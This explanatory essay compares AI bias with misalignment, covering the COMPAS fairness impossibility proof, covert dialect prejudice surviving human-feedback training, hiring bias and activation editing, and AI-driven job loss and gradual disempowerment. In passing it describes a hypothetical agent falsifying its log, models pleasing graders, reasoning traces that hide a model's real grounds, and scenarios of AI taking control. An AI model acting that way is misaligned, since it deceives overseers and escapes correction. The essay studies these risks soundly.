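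Brian Christian made the comparison between bias and misalignment widely known with *The Alignment Problem* (2020), which he based on interviews with researchers. The New York Times later listed it first among the five best books about AI. Christian starts with biased systems, including a risk score for criminal defendants, and then explains how machines learn from rewards. The last part covers how machines might learn human values and also discusses existential risk. In the Literary Hub interview *How Can Machines Learn Human Values?*, Christian agreed that discrimination was one of the field's main concerns, for both ethics and safety, and traced it partly to the basic way people train these systems.

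A 2022 Vox article more bluntly described alignment as "just the problem of AI bias writ (terrifyingly) large". Its reasoning was that society is handing decisions to systems that people don't fully understand and can't always audit. That fairly describes a shared danger, but "just" goes too far, because part of the dispute over the risk score with which Christian begins would remain even if the score did exactly what everyone had asked.

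### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

COMPAS is a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the label meant the same for both groups, since about the same share of Black and White defendants who had it went on to reoffend. Both were right about the data, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, a score that satisfies Northpointe's test must fail ProPublica's.

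The proof uses four quantities, which can differ between groups:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk label.

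The relation between them follows from counting people:

1. In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The score misses a fraction FNR of them, so pN × (1 − FNR) people get a correct high-risk label.
2. For every PPV correct high-risk labels there are 1 − PPV wrong ones. The number of wrong ones is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The number of people who don't reoffend is (1 − p)N. Dividing the wrong labels by this number gives the false positive rate.

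N cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for two groups, its false positive rate can differ between them only through p/(1 − p), where p is a group's base rate. Groups with different base rates must therefore have different false positive rates, unless the score never wrongly labels anyone high-risk.

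Suppose a risk tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The tool labels 400 of them high-risk, along with 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend (20 per cent). In group B, the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people reoffend. The tool labels 160 of them high-risk, along with 40 of the 800 people who don't reoffend (5 per cent). People who don't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B.

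A designer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making something else unequal:

| Choice | FPR, A and B | PPV, A and B | FNR, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label's meaning and the missed share equal | 20% and 5% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% |
| Make the score less accurate for group B | 20% and 20% | 80% and 50% | 20% and 20% |
| Give far fewer high-risk labels in group A | 5% and 5% | 80% and 80% | 80% and 20% |

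Each choice is fair in one sense and unfair in another. The second harms 120 more people in group B and helps nobody in group A. The third rates four out of five reoffenders in group A as low-risk, and some of their victims will probably also be in group A.

In the real data, from Broward County in Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica's ratio was closer to two because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

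Chouldechova also worked out that if a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average gap in sentence length between harmless people in the two groups is that amount times the gap in false positive rates. With the first choice in the table and a label that adds 12 months, harmless people in group A would serve 1.8 months more on average than those in group B.

### What control cannot settle

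A scoring system can follow its owners' instructions exactly and still be unjust. It would produce whichever row of the table they asked for, but someone has to choose that row, and alignment research can't determine which one they should choose.

Better prediction helps somewhat. If the PPV rose to 0.95 and the FNR fell to 0.05, the false positive rates would be 5 per cent and 1.25 per cent. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged. More capable AI could therefore ease this conflict, whereas safety researchers expect greater capability to make a misaligned system more dangerous.

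Some of the conflict may come from bad data. Official records show whom the authorities caught, which is only a proxy for who broke the law. A paper by Loftus and colleagues, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, gives the example of police who are quicker to decide that members of minorities have violated parole. A score could satisfy Northpointe's test or ProPublica's and still reproduce that bias. If the true base rates were equal, accurate records would remove the conflict, and COMPAS would have a proxy problem like the health programme's. But nobody knows the true rates, and in some other cases the conflict is real because base rates do differ, as when a disease is more common in one group.

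Courts can also change how they use the high-risk label. Chouldechova limited her argument to cases where the label leads to a harsher penalty, and noted that some courts use scores to decide who gets help. A false positive does much less damage if it leads to an offer of support instead of a longer sentence. Judges and legislators would have to make this change, but the software could stay the same.

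A benefits agent that treated every group equally but falsified its log would be misaligned, yet it could meet any of these fairness criteria. The criteria compare decisions between groups and don't test whether a system is honest or would accept correction. Bias and misalignment therefore overlap, but either can occur without the other.

### Prejudice that human feedback left in place

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because the main method for aligning them also affects how they treat different groups. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, which serves as a proxy for human judgement.

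In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used about 2,000 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and translations of them into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability each model assigned to various adjectives coming next. They never mentioned race in this test, but in a second test they asked the models about African Americans openly.

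Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5 to see what the feedback had changed. They rated the models' adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the question named African Americans, the average rating rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, and words such as "brilliant" replaced words such as "aggressive". When the prompt contained only text in the dialect, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-3.5's top adjectives for speakers of the dialect included "lazy" and "dirty".

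The prejudice also affected decisions. In imaginary trials for first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases when the defendant's statement was in African American English and in 22.8 per cent when it was in standard English. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

A likely explanation is that raters notice open racism and mark it down but seldom think to check for prejudice against a dialect, so training improves only what they check. Safety researchers worry about the same weakness under the name of scalable oversight. The result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 intended to deceive anyone, because training had changed its response to one cue and not to another. The evidence is also limited. OpenAI may have changed more than human feedback between the two models, and the sentencing task was unrealistic, since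 courts don't sentence people on the basis of a tweet. All 12 models are also several generations old.

Later research has found problems in the reward models themselves. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also wrote *The Alignment Problem*, studied ten open-source reward models. The researchers asked for "the greatest thing ever" in one word and had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000, as an answer. The models ranked the answers quite differently, even when they came from the same developer. The researchers also found systematically low scores for words that refer to certain groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people.

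Christian and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. Hateful answers often name a group, so a reward model trained to give hateful answers low scores might also learn to give the group's name a low score. If they are right, an effort to prevent harm has created a new bias, much as methods for reducing toxic language did in the research by Weidinger and colleagues. However, one-word answers to an odd question are very different from ordinary use, and a low score for a word does not necessarily lead to a decision against a person. The team could study only open models because no major laboratory had released its own reward model.

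### Hiring bias that came back

Earlier studies had found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed racial and gender bias when language models screened job applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first confirmed this by giving models the same applications under names that suggested different races or genders. The gap in interview rates was small.

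The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the instructions against discrimination stayed in place. When three commercial models were asked to explain their reasoning before deciding, the bias disappeared in one setting but returned once the researchers added the 10 per cent limit. An employer who had tested a model in one setting could not have predicted its behaviour in another.

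Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. This doesn't necessarily contradict the dialect study, because the two studies used different cues. GPT-3.5 had also described African Americans favourably when the question named them. Human feedback might therefore have produced a preference for candidates with recognisably Black names without changing the prejudice against the dialect. Nobody has shown this, and the two studies tested different models. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the company's own talk of diversity was responsible by removing it from Meta's description, and the bias stayed about the same.

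The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. This matters for AI safety because some safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. The method may work better on hard problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps than on résumé screening, where a model can easily reject a candidate for one reason and write down another that sounds plausible.

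Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal representations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The edit works as follows:

1. Give the model many texts that differ in the race or gender they suggest, and record its activations.
2. Subtract the average for one group from the average for the other. The result is a direction along which the model represents the difference between them.
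3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Each time the model reads an application, move its activations to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest unchanged.

If the averages for two groups along the direction were 3 and −1, the edit would give every candidate a value of 1. This leaves the model with much less information about which group a candidate belongs to. In the realistic settings, bias fell below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. The directions came from invented scenarios that indicated race through names or explicit statements, but the edit also worked on résumés where the only clue was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College.

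The edit had small side effects on most models. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a percentage point in two of the four models and by 3.7 points in the worst case. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could try it only on open models. An employer who rents a commercial model would depend on the developer to make the edit.

Editing deals with only one source of bias. The health algorithm had no information about race, and it was biased because its target was wrong. Removing every trace of race from its internals would probably not have fixed that. Editing also doesn't settle which row to choose in the table of error rates. Treating identical résumés identically doesn't help applicants whose résumés are weaker because an earlier employer discriminated against them.

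### Shared tools, and some shared causes

The editing method came from research on why models refuse harmful requests, and other researchers use related methods to make models more honest. Marks works at Anthropic, and Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. This is good evidence that the two communities can share tools, but it does little to show that bias and misalignment share causes, since the same tool can be useful for unrelated problems.

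Human feedback is a shared cause with better evidence behind it. Raters reward what they can see, so a model can score well and still be prejudiced against a dialect or tend to please the grader. Choosing the wrong target is another shared cause, as in the health programme. Other causes apply to only one of the two problems. Language models probably pick up much of their prejudice from text on the web, and unequal base rates already exist in the world. Neither has much to do with why an AI might resist shutdown, since Häggström's argument about that would apply even if nobody had ever been prejudiced.

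Bias and misalignment can interact even where their causes differ. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against having one team handle fairness and another handle alignment without asking how the two fit together. Such teams may reinvent each other's ideas and overlook problems that fall between their areas. For example, a team that trains a model to be harmless may never check how its reward model scores the names of ethnic groups. If the fairness team then tests only the finished product, it may not discover where the bias came from.

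### Whose values should a model follow?

It is incomplete to call a model "aligned" without saying with whom. In training from human feedback, developers write the guidelines and paid raters interpret them, while most of the people the model will affect have no say. One response is to train the model on preferences collected from a much wider public, but this again raises the problem of how to combine those preferences fairly.

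Reward models usually rely on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two scores. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A, an answer that recommends strict discipline for children, and 40 per cent prefer B, which recommends a gentler approach. The reward model learns to score A about 0.41 higher. It would learn the same gap if every rater were undecided and chose A six times out of ten, so its scores don't distinguish a divided public from an unsure one. A language model trained hard enough to maximise the score will give A to everybody. If the same 40 per cent are in the minority on question after question, they lose every time, even though the average rater is satisfied. The average can hide this, just as overall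 accuracy can hide a high error rate for one group.

When people rank three answers, the majority preferences may be inconsistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Whoever builds the reward model has to decide which majority to overrule, much as the designer of a risk score has to decide which error rates to leave unequal.

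Safety researchers can reply that preventing a catastrophe requires very little agreement, since nearly everybody wants to stay alive and wants somebody to be able to switch off a dangerous AI. This is a good answer on extinction, but a weaker one on who should control the off switch, because a system that perfectly obeys one government or company could be very dangerous for everyone else.

Another reply is to let each user choose. This works for matters such as tone, or advice that affects only the person who asks, but not when a model allocates something scarce. If one patient thinks places in a health programme should go to the sickest and another thinks they should go to those most likely to recover, the hospital can't follow both.

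Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to accept correction, because a person reaching for the off switch gives it information about what they want. But people want different things, and the machine or its designers must still decide how much weight to give each person's wishes.

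The most promising reply is to focus on fair procedures. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule is perfect, but some may still be better than others. Democracies have the same difficulty, and citizens accept many decisions they dislike because they had a say and can try to reverse them later. Developers could measure the preferences of different groups separately, publish the disagreements, and let a representative body decide how to settle them. Huang and colleagues' experiment with public deliberation was a step in this direction. Participants would also need to be able to change their decisions after seeing the results, which only works if the AI system accepts the change. Fair procedures therefore depend on some success in alignment, even though alignment can't settle what is fair.

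## Is mass job loss a step towards losing control to AI?

An AI system can do exactly what its owner wants and still put people out of work. Economists who study automation ask which tasks machines will take over and how jobs and wages will change. People in AI ethics are usually more concerned with employers' power over people who still have jobs, including those who label data and moderate content for AI companies. Some people in AI safety ask whether humanity could keep control of its own affairs if nobody needed human work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the worldwide distribution of AI's benefits as one of the problems that ethics and safety researchers study in isolation from each other.

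### Which tasks machines take over

Frey and Osborne's 2013 study is best known for estimating that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. With help from machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could do 70 occupations. They then used an algorithm to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on ratings of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one required. They were estimating what might become technically possible, though newspapers often treated the figure as a forecast of unemployment. Economists writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later looked at what individual workers do and put the share at 9 per cent. Their estimate was lower because most people in supposedly high-risk occupations also do things that are hard to automate.

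Economists now usually think in terms of tasks. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo arrange all the tasks in an economy along a line of length 1, from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version firms spend the same amount on every task, so workers receive a share N − I of total income. With output Y and L workers, this gives:

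average wage = (N − I) × Y / L

Automation lets machines do more tasks, which shrinks workers' share of income, but it also raises output because machines do the work more cheaply. New tasks replace the oldest ones.

Suppose people do 60 tasks out of 100 and machines take over 6 of them. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 54 per cent, so wages rise only if output grows by more than about 11 per cent (60 divided by 54 is about 1.11). If 6 new tasks that only people can do then replace 6 that machines used to do, the share returns to 60 per cent. In the United States it has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, so new tasks seem to have roughly kept up with automation.

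This reassuring history depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks. If machines could do each new task as soon as it appeared, N − I would shrink towards zero. People might still find work, but no employer would pay them more than a machine would cost to do the same job.

### Power at work

Researchers in AI ethics often study algorithmic management, in which software assigns work, sets pay, monitors workers or recommends whom to dismiss. The Uber drivers whom Binns and colleagues studied still had work but knew less about how their pay was set. A warehouse worker whose scanner counts every pause has a similar problem. National employment and wage statistics would hardly reflect either problem, because the complaint is about who has the information and whether the worker can challenge a decision.

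Other researchers study the workers AI companies depend on. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that an outsourcing company, Sama, had paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI needed the labels for a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. Some of the workers said the job had traumatised them, a harm that testing the finished model would not have revealed.

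These workers were badly paid although an AI company needed them. AI safety researchers who write about labour worry instead about a situation in which nobody needs the workers.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The most discussed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same set of American firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then divided the occupations into five groups.

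Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported 16 per cent in the previous version of the paper, but that figure adjusts for shocks to individual firms, so it isn't comparable.

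Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment was flat or rising where they use it as an aid. Older workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Losses among the young are compatible with that finding because young workers made up only 7.4 per cent of employment in the sample, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). Even if all of them worked in exposed occupations, a 19 per cent shortfall would reduce total employment by only about 1.4 per cent.

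AI may not be the cause of the gap, which shrinks when the researchers take education into account and is smaller in national surveys. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

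A Danish study instead compared how the earnings of chatbot users and non-users had changed since before ChatGPT. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as users having always earned more. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In the revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), they estimated that the average effect on earnings and hours was about zero two years after ChatGPT's release, and they could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent.

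Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This counts against AI as the explanation, though not decisively. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to replace them, or because a rival that uses AI has taken its customers, and comparing users with non-users would not reveal either effect. The records also end in December 2024, when AI systems could do much less on their own than they can now. At workplaces with active chatbot policies, about 17 per cent of users reported entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, these would count as an increase in N.

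The newest American evidence is mixed:

- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking made no difference.
- The Yale Budget Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment in October, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.
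- Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report that the economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend of 2005 to 2019 would predict. The researchers say that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may also be responsible.
- Goldman Sachs found that people who lost highly exposed jobs from 2025 onwards searched about a month longer than other laid-off workers, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. The survey it used doesn't ask whether AI caused the dismissal.

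AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but nobody has detected a general fall in the demand for human work.

### Why full automation could still be coming

Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office, thinks present data have "very little predictive power" for the labour market five or more years from now. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), he expects significant job losses over the next two decades but thinks most of the people affected will find new work. One scenario he published with two colleagues has 3 million Americans, about 2 per cent of the labour force, out of work because of AI at any given time. That would be a serious social problem but nowhere near the end of human labour.

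In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can rise for years while machines take over more tasks, and then collapse before the last task is automated. This is probably because the tasks still left to people become bottlenecks, so those who can do them earn more, until too few such tasks remain to employ everyone. We therefore cannot tell from stable or rising wages today whether a collapse will follow. The same simulations include a scenario in which automation stalls and wages recover. A lasting fall in the workers' share of income, with machines taking most new tasks straight away, would be better evidence that full automation was near.

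### From lost jobs to lost control

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, is the best-known attempt to connect job loss with existential risk. Unlike most arguments in AI safety, it doesn't require any AI to rebel. Each system could follow its instructions while people as a whole lost influence, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough. The argument has six steps:

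1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and competition pushes firms and states to adopt it.
3. As institutions stop needing people, people lose influence over them.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI pursues those rewards more effectively than people did.
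5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
6. People eventually can't command resources or change course, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

A worker can buy a cup of coffee today because farmers, hauliers and baristas want her money, which she has mainly because she can do useful work. If AI did her job, they would have less reason to supply her. The coffee trade might eventually lose land and energy to data centres.

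Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument but put more emphasis on powerful people. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than countries that depend on their people's work. A government that can get its money from these resources has less reason to build schools. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their money from AI to behave the same way.

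They say it would begin with "pyramid replacement", in which a firm first hires fewer juniors, then stops hiring them, then dismisses its lower ranks, and finally replaces its managers. The slowdown in hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fits the first stage. But firms also hire fewer juniors when interest rates rise, and the payroll data doesn't show that the later stages will follow.

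The two essays differ over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly fear a permanent aristocracy of people who owned AI at the right moment. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners may lose control, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. Only the second outcome is strictly a loss of control to AI, though most people might find it hard to tell the two apart.

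### Do states serve people because they need them?

Resource-rich countries are the closest thing to a test of the first step. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty despite their states' oil wealth. This is hard to believe of Oman. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

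Norway has done better still. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country ranks near the top of the world for human development. It was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway isn't a full test of the argument, because oil provides only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue and the country still needs its people as nurses, soldiers and engineers.

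Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either, as the Kenyan data workers found. So only a modest version of the first step is true. Depending on people gives institutions one reason to serve them, but good institutions can survive when that reason weakens.

### Will AI replace people almost everywhere?

The second step is a forecast about technology and its adoption. Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI has progressed very fast, but adoption is slower. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could automate or assist with 41 per cent of all work tasks, yet only about a third of firms' experiments with it succeed. He expects the success rate to improve as cheaper and more specialised systems become available.

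Some people may keep their jobs because customers prefer a human. Drago and Laine reply that parents may still want human teachers, but that nobody with money will have a reason to fund schools. They assume that parents have already lost their income and their votes, which their argument is supposed to establish. Even so, a few protected professions wouldn't restore everybody else's bargaining power.

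### Votes and the people who carry out orders

A government may still need people's votes even if it doesn't need their work. Pensioners can't strike and pay little tax on wages, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in many rich democracies. Drago and Laine themselves treat votes and credible threats to a regime as separate from economic usefulness. They say an autocrat in Oman built a welfare state because he feared revolt.

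Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections depend on people in other roles. A president who ignored a defeat today would need officials, police and soldiers to cooperate, and many might refuse. If AI did their work, refusal would no longer be a check, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Politicians might also come to depend on AI to draft and explain laws too complicated for anyone else to follow.

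The jobs that matter most for keeping control of the state are those in its courts, police and army. If people still held those jobs, a country could remove its government even with half its adults unemployed. It might be unable to do so if AI ran those institutions, even with full employment. Mass unemployment would weaken people's position, but on its own it is neither necessary nor sufficient for losing control of the state.

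The fourth step raises a similar issue about companies. Employees of a harmful business can resign or tell a journalist, but AI workers might do neither. Training models to refuse harmful work would help, but it would also let developers decide what counts as harmful.

### Owning the machines

If everyone owned shares in AI companies, people without jobs could live on dividends, and nobody would have to be poor even if the workers' share of income fell to zero. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's objection that ownership is not enough to keep power when an economy changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy was very rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

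The comparison isn't exact. Aristocrats mostly owned land, while a modern pension fund can own part of every listed company, so it can share in whatever industry comes next. Many aristocratic families also lost influence without becoming poor, an outcome most people would accept. A bigger difficulty is that most people own very little, so somebody would first have to give them shares. They would also depend on the state to keep enforcing property rights after it had stopped needing its citizens.

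### Does the damage spread, and can people undo it?

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes. They add that harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going without followers.

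Tobacco also shows that people can reverse this kind of damage. Doctors and campaigners persuaded many governments to restrict smoking, though only after millions of deaths. Kulveit and colleagues would say that people could still organise then, and that governments still needed healthy citizens.

The sixth step has the least evidence, and history offers little because every past regime depended on people's cooperation and could fall without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI doing work people used to do is an existential problem only if people permanently lose the means to revise the arrangement. A depression that voters could end at the next election would be an ordinary disaster, even if it contributed to accumulative risk.

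According to Drago and Laine, one measurable sign that the curse is taking hold is that a state's dependence on AI companies begins to resemble Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil, which provides 75 per cent of its revenue. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022.

### Remedies that serve both agendas, and some that don't

| Remedy | For workers now | For keeping control later |
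|---|---|---|
| Rules on algorithmic management | Direct help with pay, monitoring and dismissal | Some help, if people keep real authority over decisions |
| Bargaining rights | Direct help | Strong while employers need workers, weaker afterwards |
| Cash payments from taxes on AI | Income for those who lose jobs | Prevents poverty but increases dependence on the state |
| Windfall clause | None | Shares money but not decisions |
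| Publicly funded jobs | Work and better wages | Some help, if the work is really needed |
| Slowing AI development | Delays job losses but leaves present conditions alone | Gives institutions time to adapt |

Cash payments show most clearly how the agendas can diverge. A monthly payment obviously helps someone who has lost a job, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it shifts the burden of supporting people onto the state, which their taxes used to fund. This is a reason to protect the payments by law and to strengthen elections and courts at the same time, rather than to leave people without money. *Position* recommends taxing AI early, while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

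Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away part of its profits if they ever reach an extraordinary share of the world's output. Signing costs little now, because no company knows whether it will earn such profits. Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year and a company has promised half of its profits above 1 per cent of that amount. If it earned $2 trillion, it would owe $400 billion, or about $50 for each person on Earth. This could do a great deal for the poorest, but it couldn't replace wages. The promise may also be hard to enforce. Drago and Laine point out that OpenAI originally meant to share its profits above a certain level with the world, and later began removing the limit.

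Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, prefers full employment to cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend revenue from AI-driven growth on jobs in care, education and public services, partly because workers can demand better conditions when employers compete for them. This plan would serve both agendas as long as people did the work better than machines. If the state were paying them only to keep them busy, it could stop without losing much, and they would have no more leverage than people who received cash.

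Workplace rules overlap with AI safety more than they may seem to. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to take any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, and it gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect firms to look for ways around such rules because oversight is slow and expensive. Having a manager approve a thousand automated dismissals a day would not meet the aims of either labour protection or AI safety.

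Slowing development would do little for an Uber driver or a data worker in Nairobi, and might even reduce the demand for data work. It would also delay whatever AI can contribute to medicine and living standards. It would give those who fear disempowerment more time, but a country that slowed down alone could fall behind others that had handed more of their economy to AI. Drago and Laine would rather change what developers build, favouring tools that make people more productive over systems that replace them. The payroll data give this some support, since young people's employment fell mainly where AI was doing tasks outright. However, a tool that improves every few months may soon be able to do the work without its user.

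Bargaining rights fit both agendas best, at least for now. Moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union in 2023, and Hollywood's writers won contractual limits on AI the same year because studios couldn't yet make films without writers. Workers with this leverage can also demand things that would outlast it, such as shares in the company, seats on its board or a legal right to human review.

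## Is military AI a common cause?

People in AI safety worry about autonomous weapons partly because these weapons, unlike soldiers, can't refuse an order to crush a government's opponents. Humanitarian lawyers became concerned about them for a different reason, the killing of civilians.

### One attack or a whole war

Lawyers and campaigners usually begin by considering a single attack. Somebody activates an autonomous weapon, which compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target and attacks when they match. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

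International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. An autonomous weapon's sensor might detect a rifle but not that the man holding it is trying to surrender. If the weapon kills him, the commander can say she couldn't have predicted it, and the programmer can say he never chose the target.

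Even a fairly accurate system can flag mostly civilians if fighters are rare. Suppose 1,000 fighters live among 99,000 civilians, and a system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. It flags 900 fighters and 990 civilians, so more than half of those flagged are civilians. Base rates have the same effect in Chouldechova's formula for risk scores.

Researchers in AI safety are more likely to think about whole wars, and about what might happen as AI takes over more of the fighting:

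- Armies may use systems before testing them properly, because each fears that a rival will get there first.
- Machines on opposing sides may react to each other faster than people can intervene, so that a small clash becomes a large war and perhaps a nuclear one.
- A misaligned AI that already controls weapons would have less to do to take power.
- A small group of people could use obedient machines to seize power for themselves.

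The speed of decisions has mattered before. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

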